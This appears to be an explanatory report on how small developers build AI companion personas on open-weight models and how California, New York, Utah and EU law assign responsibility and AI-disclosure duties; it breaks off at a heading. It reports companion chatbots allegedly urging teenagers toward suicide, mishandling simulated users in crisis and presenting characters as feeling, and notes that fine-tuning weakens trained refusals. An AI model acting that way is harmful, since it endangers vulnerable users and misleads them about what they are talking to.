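# Governing fictional AI personas built by small developers on open-weight models

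## How small developers build a persona from an open-weight model

An AI persona is a fictional character that a language model plays in conversation. It has a name, a history, a way of speaking and often a stated relationship to the user, such as friend, lover, mentor or newly conscious machine. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) traces companion-like talk with computers back to ELIZA, a program of the 1960s, but the consumer business is more recent. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companion app Replika had half a million downloads in April 2020, at the height of the pandemic, which was its best month up to that point.

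A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, learned from text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, have published weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, even if its licence restricts how they may use it, so a hobbyist or a two-person company can offer an AI companion without training a model from scratch.

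Governing such a product means finding someone who has some control over it. US companion chatbot laws place duties on an "operator", roughly the person who offers the chatbot to users. Other rules work through the app store, the payment firm, the website that hosts a file or the organisation that trained the model. How the developer built a persona determines which of these parties exist and what each could do about it.

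### The build, layer by layer

The developer starts at a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where people share weights, and picks a model partly by size, which determines what hardware can run it. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 16 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes. Rounding the numbers to 4 bits, a form of compression called quantisation, reduces that to about 4 gigabytes plus some working space, which a gaming PC or a good laptop can handle. It also reduces quality somewhat. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits, which for most people means renting a server.

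The upstream developer, the organisation that trained the model, chooses what goes into the weights and which licence to attach. It can withdraw the download, but it cannot alter or delete the copies people already have. It also does not learn how people use those copies, because a weights file is only data and sends nothing back.

Some builders then fine-tune the model. They collect example dialogue in the voice they want and train the model a little further on it, which shifts the output towards that voice. Training every weight is expensive, so developers usually use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For example, one block of weights, W, might be a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million in total. The developer trains two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and runs the model with W + BA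 in place of W. Together, B and A hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the number in W. They are saved as a small add-on file, called an adapter, which one person can afford to make and can post on a hub.

Fine-tuning tends to make a persona's voice more stable than written instructions do. It can also weaken refusals that the upstream developer trained into the model. Whoever did the fine-tuning controls the resulting weights until they upload them. After that, the hub can remove the page but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

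The character is usually described in a text file. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated story worlds, used what it calls a persona card, a single block of text that the software places word for word in every prompt. The model receives this description again at each turn and continues the text accordingly, without permanently becoming the character. The 300 cards in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a project on testing role-play models, have headings for identity, personality, speaking style, likes and dislikes, background, current scene, example dialogue and guidelines for interaction. Character.AI, a large platform for user-made characters, requires only a name and a greeting, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026).

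None of this takes programming. If a developer adds a line to a character's card saying that she is conscious and dreads deletion, most models will play her that way, and removing the line usually stops this. Anyone with a copy of the file and a text editor can make the same changes. Sites that host characters can screen them, with mixed results. *Mafia Romance* notes that Character.AI had a basic keyword filter at the time of the study, but the researchers still came across a chatbot described as a "pedophile", which they reported.

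The chat program has to handle memory separately, because the model retains nothing between requests. It sends the recent conversation along with each new message, so the model appears to remember it. When the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the program drops or summarises the older parts. Many programs also store notes about the user in a database and insert the relevant ones later. Whoever runs that database can read, edit, lose or wipe it. If it is wiped, a user who has talked to Mara for a year loses that relationship, even though the weights and the character file are intact.

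This layer also does the most damage when it leaks. In 2024 a hacker took the database of Muah.ai, a site for "uncensored" AI partners. 404 Media's *Hacked AI Girlfriend Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the data linked users' sexual prompts to their email addresses, many apparently containing real names.

The interface is the part the user sees, such as a website, a phone app or a bot inside a messaging service. It assembles the prompt, shows the reply, and is the natural place for a notice that the character is AI, an age check, a content filter or a link to a crisis line. The developer can add or remove any of these, and so can anyone else if the interface's code is published. An early example of published code is GirlfriendGPT, a persona that the developer Enias Cailliau modelled on a real partner and ran on Telegram, where it sent voice memos and selfies.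 Cailliau then put the code online so that others could build their own, as Vice's *A Developer Made Software to Turn Anyone Into an AI Girlfriend* describes.

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) reports that most safety measures are proprietary systems inside commercial chatbot products. A small developer who downloads only the weights therefore gets whatever caution the model learned in training, but none of the filters around it. The same paper presents SHIELD, an open safety layer that other developers could add to a companion. Its evaluation used 100 synthetic conversations, which is weak evidence for trusting it with a user in crisis, but it suggests that a hobbyist need not write such a filter alone.

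The developer can run the model on a home computer, on a rented server, or through an inference host, a company that runs models for others and charges by use. A host partly chooses how much it knows about its customers' personas. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers. The records covered the model, timing, billing location and number of tokens (word fragments) in each request, but no conversation text. To find out what people used the models for, OpenRouter ran an automatic classifier on up to the first 1,000 characters of about 0.25% of prompts, with users' consent. A host can refuse a customer, but the customer can run the same weights with a competitor, often by changing an address and a key in the settings. If the developer runs the model at home, there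 is no host. Aubakirova and colleagues concede that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, and that no central provider can see that use.

Some developers add payment as the last layer. Companion services sell subscriptions, in-app currency and access to explicit content, and some show adverts. App stores and card companies can refuse to process payments, which may be the fastest way to close a business but has no effect on a persona that is free to use.

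### The same persona on a closed model

A persona on a closed model can have the same character file, memory and interface as one on an open-weight model, but the provider holds the weights, every message passes through its servers, and the developer connects with a secret key. The provider can log the traffic, filter it, replace the model or cancel the key. Cancelling the key silences the persona for all its users at once, at least until the developer finds another model. *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026), by the mobile security company Oversecured, reported a companion or chatbot app that shipped with its developer's OpenAI key in the code, a security blunder that also shows how much can depend on one credential.

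Sacra's *Stack Ownership Shapes Character AI*, a piece of investor research, points out that sites such as JanitorAI and DreamGF can launch quickly on another company's model but pay the provider more with every long role-play session. Developers who rent an open-weight model by the request work in much the same way and also pay for usage, but they can leave the provider and keep using the same model.

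Someone running the weights at home can keep using an old model for as long as they have the files, but users of a hosted service can't, whichever kind of model it runs on. When Character.AI introduced a chat model called PipSqueak 2, the company's feedback thread drew about 1,000 comments, almost all hostile, according to 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*.

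### Four cases

Persona projects on open weights come in a few common forms. The details of the following examples are invented.

The subscription app belongs to a company of two founders. It offers a customisable companion in both major app stores for $10 a month. Its 4,000 subscribers bring in about $40,000 a month before the stores' commission and the server bill. The founders fine-tuned an open-weight model, run it on rented machines and keep every conversation in their own database.

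One person built the hobby website under a pseudonym. It offers a single character, an android who insists she is awake, and gets a few hundred visitors a week. The site is free and has no accounts or adverts. It forwards messages to an inference host, which the hobbyist pays about $30 a month out of pocket.

The developer uploaded a two-page character description to a model hub, along with an adapter that makes the model speak in the character's voice. Several thousand people have downloaded the description. The developer doesn't run a service for them, make any money from the character, or see their conversations.

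To use the persona locally, a downloader loads the file and an open-weight model into a free chat program on a laptop, switches off the network connection and starts talking.

| Case | Who runs the model | Who holds the conversations | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription app | The company, on rented servers | The company | App stores, payment firms, the server company |
| Hobby website | An inference host | The hobbyist, and the host if it keeps logs | The inference host, the company hosting the site |
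| Shared file | Nobody, until someone loads it | Whoever loads it | The hub, for new downloads only |
| Local use | The user | The user | Nobody without access to the user's machine |

These cases overlap. The app's founders could load the shared file, and if the app stores removed their app, they could post their own character and adapter on a hub the same day. A measure that closes a product may therefore leave the persona in circulation, with fewer people able to add safeguards.

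### The size and shape of the market

Rauh and colleagues, citing a TechCrunch report, give 16 active companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, searched Apple's and Google's stores in October 2025 and found 489 distinct apps that advertised companionship. The 337 and 489 figures come from different methods, so the difference between them does not measure growth from July to October.

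User-made characters are common. Of the 29 apps that Brigham and colleagues tried out and could classify, 16 let users create companions and share them publicly.

Websites are harder to count. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) examined 110 mostly web-based platforms and estimated between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide in early 2025. The range is wide because between a third and six-sevenths of the total is a guess at how much use of ChatGPT and similar assistants amounts to companionship. Among the companies with identifiable headquarters, 52% were in the United States, about 10% in China and 9% in Singapore, though the search was in English and will have missed many others. The paper found revenue figures for only about 4% of the romantic and sexual companion companies.

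None of these counts separates products built on open-weight models from those built on closed models, and outsiders often cannot tell which kind a product uses because many companies do not disclose their model. Brigham and colleagues had to judge apps by their features and marketing because checking further would sometimes have required knowledge of the apps' internal workings. In a forensic study of leading companion apps, Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) describe the cloud systems behind them as opaque. Policy documents occasionally contain a clue. Jupi AI's included a warning that third-party model providers might train on users' data.

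Character.AI, the best-documented case of a persona company using open-weight models, is a large company that began by training its own models. In a 2024 statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, it said it would use other developers' models more and put more effort into further training and product features. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, later told Wired that it relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* records that the company reported millions of monthly users in April 2026 and makes its money from adverts and subscriptions.

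The evidence is patchier for smaller developers. The hacker who broke into Muah.ai described the site as "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together", which suggests that it used an open-weight model but doesn't prove it, because open-source code can also call a closed model.

Using category data that began in May 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues found that role play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter. It was the largest single use of these models there, well ahead of programming at 15 to 20%. Closed models' share of all role-play traffic on the service fell from roughly 70% in May to 42% late in the year. The role-play category includes games, interactive fiction and adult content as well as companions, so companionship accounts for at most 52% of the open-weight tokens, and the data cover only one service.

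### Harms and reported benefits

The push to regulate AI companions came from fears that users would grow dependent, that personas would encourage self-harm, that people would come to believe a program loves them, and that children would be exposed to all of these risks. The retired judge John G. Browning (2026) recounts in a law journal that wrongful-death suits are pending in several US states after teenagers killed themselves, allegedly at the urging of AI companions. Rauh and colleagues audited five popular apps and found that all five presented their characters as having inner states such as emotions. They also cite a US survey in which 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once. In Brigham and colleagues' sample, five of the 24 apps with an adult rating never confirmed the user's age inside the app.

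*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on self-harm. Its researchers played simulated users in a suicidal crisis against companion apps and general assistants, and counted red-flagged behaviours in each trial. With a 68-year-old widow at the planning stage, the companions averaged 29.2 flags and the general assistants 7.7. With a 17-year-old boy, the averages were 18.3 and 5.1. The characters may explain some of the difference, because the companions tested were Replika and three Character.AI personas, one of them a bully that produced the worst result of all. If so, a page of text written by a persona's developer can make a model markedly more dangerous to a person in crisis.

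Users' own accounts are often more positive. Brigham and colleagues cite an analysis of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, in which 25.4% of the posts studied reported a net benefit and 3.0% described harm. People who join such a forum are presumably having good experiences, so the ratio can't represent users in general, but it does make the benefits hard to dismiss as imaginary. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) accepts that companions might reduce loneliness and depression, and describes the risks as underexplored and likely to vary with the user and the software.

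Nearly all of this evidence concerns large services. Brigham and colleagues excluded websites from their study and noted that websites don't go through app store review. That is a reason to expect some websites to be worse, but the study didn't test whether they are.

Shutting down a persona can also harm users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerability to a product's shutdown among the traits that put users at risk, and quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the character if their conversations ever stopped. Of the four cases, the hobby website carries this risk most clearly, because it lasts only as long as one person keeps paying for hosting.

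## Who the law treats as responsible for a persona

Laws on AI companions define both the products they cover and the people responsible for those products, and they apply only when both definitions are met. A persona built on open weights can meet the product definition when no one clearly meets the other, because one person may have trained the model, another written the character and a third deployed them, all without knowing each other.

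Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve US states with companion bot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Most apply only to bots that have human-like features and keep up a relationship over time, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. The definitions in California and New York differ in ways that matter to a hobbyist. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI systems, divides responsibility differently.

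### California: chatbot, platform and operator

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a "companion chatbot" in part as an AI system with a natural language interface. A language model behind a chat window meets this requirement, but a character file or a set of weights has no interface of its own.

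The system must also give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". Personas do this almost by definition, though a bot that picks from a fixed set of lines might not.

The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The word "capable" makes the developer's intentions largely irrelevant. *Regulating AI "Companion Chatbots"* (2026), a commentary on the law, concludes that coverage depends on what a bot can do and how it behaves, regardless of how it is marketed. Its example is a tutoring bot that remembers a student, adapts its tone and checks in regularly. A label such as "for entertainment only" would therefore not exempt a persona from the law.

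The definition then lists two ways of meeting social needs: exhibiting anthropomorphic features, and being able to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions". It is unclear whether these are requirements or examples, because the word "including" introduces them. *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, treats the relationship as a requirement, so a chatbot that does not sustain one across multiple interactions falls outside the law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) warns that whether a chatbot is covered may depend on subjective judgements about what counts as "sustained".

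The hobby website has no accounts, so it can't easily recognise a returning visitor, and the android may greet everyone as a stranger. If an "interaction" is a single exchange of messages, she sustains a relationship over many interactions in one evening, but not if it is a whole visit. SB 243 as enacted called for a break reminder every three hours during "continuing" interactions with minors, which suggests that one interaction can last for hours and favours treating a visit as one interaction. The hobbyist would lose that argument by storing the conversation in the visitor's browser and resuming it on the next visit.

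For SB 243 to apply to a product that meets the definition, someone must also qualify as its operator. The law defines an "operator" as a person who makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to a user in California, and defines that platform as one that lets a user engage with companion chatbots. It does not define "platform" any further or exempt small platforms, so a website with a single character could count.

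The duties suggest that an operator is someone closer to the product than an app store, even though "makes available" could literally cover a store that offers the app to Californians. An operator must stop chatbots on "its" platform from talking to users unless it has a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and an app store doesn't control what a companion replies. An inference host is even further removed, because it sells computing to the hobbyist and never presents the android to anyone. When users make characters on somebody else's site, as they do on Character.AI, the site is the natural operator.

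A developer who builds a persona on another organisation's model is still responsible for it. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads "operator" as including any entity that deploys a companion chatbot, and *Regulating AI "Companion Chatbots"* applies the same reading to businesses that build on third-party models. The two founders of the subscription app have the same responsibility whether they downloaded their model's weights or rented access to a closed model.

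SB 243 sets no minimum for revenue, users or staff, and it does not exempt free services. It also applies wherever the operator is based, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) points out. A hobbyist in Lisbon with a few hundred visitors a week could be an operator if even one of them is in California.

A second California law, SB 1119, adds child-safety duties, most of which begin in July 2027. The governor approved it on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the approved text. The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, but it defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, without SB 243's reference to a platform. It excludes universities and colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational settings, and employers that offer one only to staff. Most of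 its duties apply to operators who admit children, but operators who keep children out must still establish users' ages and publish a description of how they do so.

SB 1119 contains one size threshold. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year do not have to commission the independent safety audits. The subscription app takes in about $480,000 a year, so its founders are exempt from the audits, but they must still complete a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot.

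### A fictional character in a small game

SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations and similar tasks, as well as stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. Neither exclusion covers a companion persona. The video game exclusion seems more likely to apply, since personas are fictional characters and many of their developers think of themselves as making games.

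Suppose a developer makes a browser game about a long sea voyage. The player can talk to Ines, the ship's doctor, who runs on an open-weight model with a character file that includes an instruction to stay in the story. The game counts as a video game because the definition includes games designed for use with a computer monitor. Ines must also be a "feature" of the game, which is easy to show if the player can also sail the ship, but harder if the player can only talk to her.

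Under the remaining conditions, her replies must relate to the game, and she must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a dialogue on anything unrelated to the game. If Ines treats a sailor who has lost the will to live, she is discussing mental health, even if the scene fits the story.

The technology makes the exclusion even harder to use. The statute uses the word "cannot", but a character file only makes certain replies less likely. A player who tells Ines about a miserable day at school will probably get sympathy, because language models usually follow the user's lead. A filter that checks each message before it reaches Ines would block more of this, though not all. On sexual content for minors, SB 243 requires only "reasonable measures". The game exclusion doesn't include that phrase, which suggests a stricter standard. A developer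 could be confident of meeting it by having the model choose among prewritten lines, but that would remove most of the reason for using a language model.

Even if Ines fails the exclusion, she is a companion chatbot only if she also meets the main definition, and a doctor who forgets the player between sessions may not. For a small studio, wiping her memory when the game closes could be a more dependable way to avoid the definition than trying to control every topic she discusses, though it would make the game worse.

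### New York: from "AI companion" to "covered AI companion"

New York has two overlapping laws. The older one, article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user. The definition joins these three features with "and", so it doesn't cover a system that lacks any one of them.

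Morrison Foerster considers that this definition and California's regulate "substantially the same category" of systems. That is right for the subscription app, which remembers its users and asks how they are. It is less clearly right for the android, who talks about her own awakening, doesn't recognise returning visitors and has no particular reason to ask about their feelings. Article 47 therefore probably doesn't cover her. California's definition doesn't mention retained history or unprompted questions, so the Future of Privacy Forum calls it slightly broader.

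According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the California Broadband & Video Association opposed another chatbot bill partly because it considered the bill's borrowed definition too broad, and recommended a definition from New York law instead, presumably the one in article 47.

New York has since taken the opposite approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. It prohibits operators from providing listed companion-like features to minors, or to anyone whose age they have not checked. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition includes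 everything that article 47 calls an AI companion but does not require memory, emotional questions or a relationship. It covers both the android and an ordinary general-purpose assistant.

The exceptions are narrower too. Article 47 excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. S9051B has a similar exception, but only for a chatbot that is offered solely for that purpose and can't respond on other topics. It also exempts customer service bots on the same condition, and systems that a business uses internally, but it has no exception for games. Ines's developer could at least argue for an exemption in California, but in New York Ines is a covered AI companion, and her developer must either remove the listed features or check players' ages.

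Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports the Business Council of New York State's complaint that the definition was overly broad and would in effect keep minors from increasingly essential tools. The complaint about breadth is partly justified, but an operator who leaves out the listed features can still serve minors. The practical effect will depend on how much of an ordinary chatbot those features cover.

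Both New York laws define an operator as any person or business entity, or "any member, affiliate, subsidiary or beneficial owner" of an entity, who provides the companion to a user. An app founder who owns half the company and runs its servers could therefore be an operator personally. S9051B also defines a "responsible party" as anyone who controls an operator's compliance, but the act never uses the term again, so the definition seems to add nothing on its own.

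Neither law has a size threshold. Whether S9051B applies depends on where the user is physically located. Its definition of a person begins with "an individual", so a hobbyist could hardly argue that the law was meant only for companies.

### Whether uploading a file "provides" a chatbot

The website and the app each have someone who runs a service, but the developer who shared a character file and an adapter on a model hub does not run one. Whether New York law treats that developer as responsible depends largely on how the word "provides" is interpreted. No ruling on this question has come to light. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post written two days after the signing, also found no ruling or regulation applying S9051B to a specific product.

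The first argument for treating the uploader as an operator is that "provide" ordinarily means "supply". Neither law requires an operator to charge money or own the computer that runs the companion. Article 47 applies to anyone who "operates for or provides" a companion, which implies that a person can provide one without operating it, for example by supplying software that users run themselves.

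The structure of S9051B also supports treating the uploader as an operator. The bill bars operators from providing "unsafe AI companion features", meaning design features, and most of a persona's design is in its file. The uploader alone chose to write the lines that make the character declare her love or insist that she is alive. If uploaders were not covered, the app's founders could also easily avoid the law by moving their character to a hub and sending their subscribers there.

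The uploader's best reply is that a character description is only part of a system. A covered AI companion must have an interface and give ongoing responses, but a two-page description has no interface and cannot respond. S9051B separately defines an "AI model" as "a component of an information system", so the drafters knew how to refer to components but did not do so when defining an operator. The companion exists only after a downloader adds the other parts, and the downloader may rewrite the character first.

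The duties also fit the uploader badly. S9051B requires operators to determine a user's age, offer more than one way of doing so and delete the information afterwards. Someone who posts a file has no contact with the people who eventually talk to the character, and could at most put an age check in front of the download. A court might also hesitate to demand age checks from someone who has published what appears to be a short piece of fiction. Article 47 fits better. According to New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the companion must contain a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to crisis services. A developer could include such a protocol in a software package, though a line in a character file would be a weak substitute.

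The uploader has the better argument when the upload is only text. Uploading an adapter weakens that argument somewhat, because an adapter changes how the model behaves, but an adapter still can't hold a conversation by itself. The argument largely fails for a package containing the model, the character and a chat window that opens with one click, since the developer has then supplied every element of the definition. It also fails if the hub page lets visitors talk to the character in the browser, because somebody is then providing a chatbot, and the dispute would be over whether that is the uploader, the hub or both.

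California's SB 243 gives the uploader more protection, because a text file is hard to describe as a platform. SB 1119 might cover the uploader, since it applies to whoever makes a companion chatbot "available". But its duties are written for a continuing service, with user accounts to preserve and daily limits on time spent with chatbots "under the operator's control", and an uploader has no control over a persona once someone has downloaded it.

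When someone runs a persona on their own laptop, that person is the user, and both states' definitions are written for an operator who supplies the companion to somebody else. Popular AI (2026), a newsletter about local AI, notes in *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that S9051B does not expressly ban owning weights or running AI privately, but that publicly offering a self-hosted companion may still make someone an operator. For purely local use, responsibility could fall only on those who supplied the parts. Under SB 243, the most exposed supplier may be the developer of the free chat program, because on a literal reading the program is a platform that lets users engage with companion chatbots. There is good reason to doubt that reading, since the program contains no chatbot when the user downloads it.

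### The European Union: providers, deployers and open source

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the person who supplies an AI system from the person who uses it. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions among the systems that must let people know they are dealing with AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will presumably start from them.

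A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. Providers can be companies or individuals, inside or outside the EU, and the system can be paid or free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The provider has the duty to tell users that they are talking to AI, so a persona developer's legal position depends mainly on whether they count as a provider.

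The subscription app's company is a provider if it offers the app in the EU, even if it built the app from someone else's work. In the Commission's example, a company that modifies an existing generative system, for instance with new training data, and launches it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and other parts of the Act set the duties of those who release them.

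Article 2(10) exempts people using AI "in the course of a purely personal, non-professional activity", but only from the obligations of deployers. The Commission stresses that providers of the same system keep theirs. The exclusion therefore protects a visitor who chats with a persona, but not necessarily the hobbyist who built it and put it online.

The hobbyist's better argument concerns the phrase "places on the market". The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A free site that its owner pays to run doesn't look very commercial. But the Act's alternative test, putting a system into service, includes supply for the provider's own use and does not mention commerce. A regulator could argue that running a public website under one's own name counts as own use. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss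 a case like this one.

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibited practices in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. A companion persona that talks directly to people falls under Article 50. Even if the hobby website's provider published all its code and weights, it would still have to inform visitors.

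The shared file is more likely to fall outside Article 50. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers of free and open-source components, including data, models and tools, are not subject to the article unless the components themselves amount to an AI system. A character file and an adapter fit that description well. The licence needs checking, because the recital that the Commission cites describes licences that let people freely use, modify and redistribute the material, and some open-weight licences restrict use. Even so, Article 50 applies to systems, so a component under a restrictive licence should also fall outside it. A one-click package with a model and a chat window is a system, and its developer could be a provider even if every part is open source.

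Someone who runs the persona at home is using AI for a purely personal activity and has no deployer duties. A person who assembles the parts is arguably also the system's provider, having put it into service for their own use. This makes no practical difference, since Article 50 requires no notice where it is obvious that the other party is AI, as it is to someone who installed it.

### The four cases under the three regimes

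The EU column applies if people in the EU can use the persona, and each state column applies if the user is in that state. For local use, "Not covered" refers only to the person running the persona, not to whoever supplied its parts.

| Case | California (SB 243 and SB 1119) | New York (article 47 and S9051B) | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription app | Covered | Covered by both laws | Covered: the company is the provider |
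| Hobby website | Unsettled if the android forgets visitors; covered if she remembers them | Covered by S9051B from January 2027; probably not by article 47 | Unsettled: the site may not be a commercial activity |
| Shared character file and adapter | Unsettled: probably not a platform under SB 243, less clear under SB 1119 | Unsettled: depends on whether uploading is "providing" | Not covered, as components |
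| Local use | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

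## Laws that require a notice that the persona is AI

When a law covers a persona, the first duty of whoever is responsible for it is usually to tell users that they are talking to AI. California, New York, Utah, the EU and China all have some version of this rule. The rules differ on when the notice is due, what it must convey and how often it must appear, so a banner that satisfies one can fall short under another.

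| Law | When a notice is due | What it must convey | Repetition | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | None for adults | Injured users can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York article 47 | In every interaction with an AI companion | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start (once a day is enough), then every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
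| Utah AI Policy Act | When a customer asks, and unprompted in some high-risk interactions | The customer is dealing with generative AI | Whenever a customer asks | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | In any direct interaction, unless it is obvious | The user is interacting with an AI system | By the first interaction; for companions, probably at intervals | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
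| China's Interim Measures | In any service they cover | The user is dealing with AI, not a natural person | Again if the user shows signs of dependence | Up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if someone comes to harm |

### California's reasonable-person test

In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 243 requires an AI notice only if a reasonable person interacting with the chatbot "would be misled" into believing it is human. A particular user's belief doesn't matter. The android on the hobby website tells everyone she is a machine, so her developer probably doesn't have to give visitors a notice under this rule. Her claim to be awake may be false, but it doesn't make her seem human. A companion called Daniel, who has a photograph, a job as a carpenter and a sore back, is much more likely to need a notice.

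The statute doesn't specify whether to judge the persona alone or the whole screen. If the whole screen counts, a prominent AI label would keep a reasonable person from mistaking the persona for a human, so no notice would be required, even though the label is itself the notice. In practice, either reading leads the developer to label any persona that could pass for a person.

SB 243 sets no timing for the AI notice to adults, so one clear notice before the first message should be enough. The law also requires operators to tell every user, on the app or web page itself, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This requirement has no reasonable-person test, so if the law covers the hobby website, the android's developer must include this warning even though she needs no AI label.

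SB 243 as enacted also required operators to tell users they knew to be minors that they were interacting with AI, and to remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot was not human. SB 1119 deleted these duties, along with one on sexual content. The amended section has no start date, but most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after signing, according to GovBuddy, so the deletion presumably applies from 1 January 2027. The replacement duties start on 1 July 2027, so for six months California would have no rule requiring repeated notices to children. This gap looks more like a drafting accident than a policy.

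From July, an operator that admits children must tell them, in language suited to a child, that they are dealing with AI, and must repeat the notice "periodically during extended interactions". The law sets no interval for the notice and relies more on time limits. By default, a child's session ends after one hour and daily use is limited to two hours, and only a parent can change either setting. Under those defaults, the old three-hour reminder would never have appeared. An operator that doesn't establish its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone.

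Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of the new rules and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

### New York's repeated notice

New York's article 47 requires a notice even if no one would mistake the AI for a human. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires an operator to notify every user at the beginning of an interaction with an AI companion, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice can be spoken or written, and it must state that the user is not communicating with a human. A badge that reads "AI companion" only implies this, so a careful developer would use words close to the statute's.

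The enacted section does not require the notice to say that the AI cannot feel human emotions, although Morrison Foerster describes the notice as including that statement. A separate New York State Senate bill would have required a fixed statement, either spoken or in bold capitals of at least 16 points, that the companion is a computer program and cannot feel human emotion. The difference matters to someone who writes fictional characters, because a user can read that Daniel is not human and carry on with the story, but a notice that he cannot feel human emotion contradicts most of what he says.

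Article 47 doesn't define when an interaction is "continuing". If a user chats for two hours, stops for dinner and then chats for two more, it's unclear whether a reminder is due. The simplest solution is to ignore the gap and count from the last notice.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Three days at the maximum would cost the subscription app more than its monthly revenue. S9051B, the newer law on features for minors (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), provides that its new article does not supersede, amend or repeal article 47, so the notice duty is unchanged.

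### Utah's duty to answer

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, was the first US state law specifically about generative AI. It requires a company to disclose that it is using generative AI when a customer asks. Amendments in force since May 2025 require disclosure even if the customer doesn't ask in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health or financial data. This requirement mainly targets licensed professions, so it would rarely apply to a companion persona. The 2024 act set fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

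Requiring the notice only when a user asks informs users who are in doubt without interrupting anyone else. But a user who is completely convinced by a persona has no reason to ask. The act also fits free products poorly because it protects customers, and it is doubtful that the hobby website has any.

### The EU's exception for the obvious

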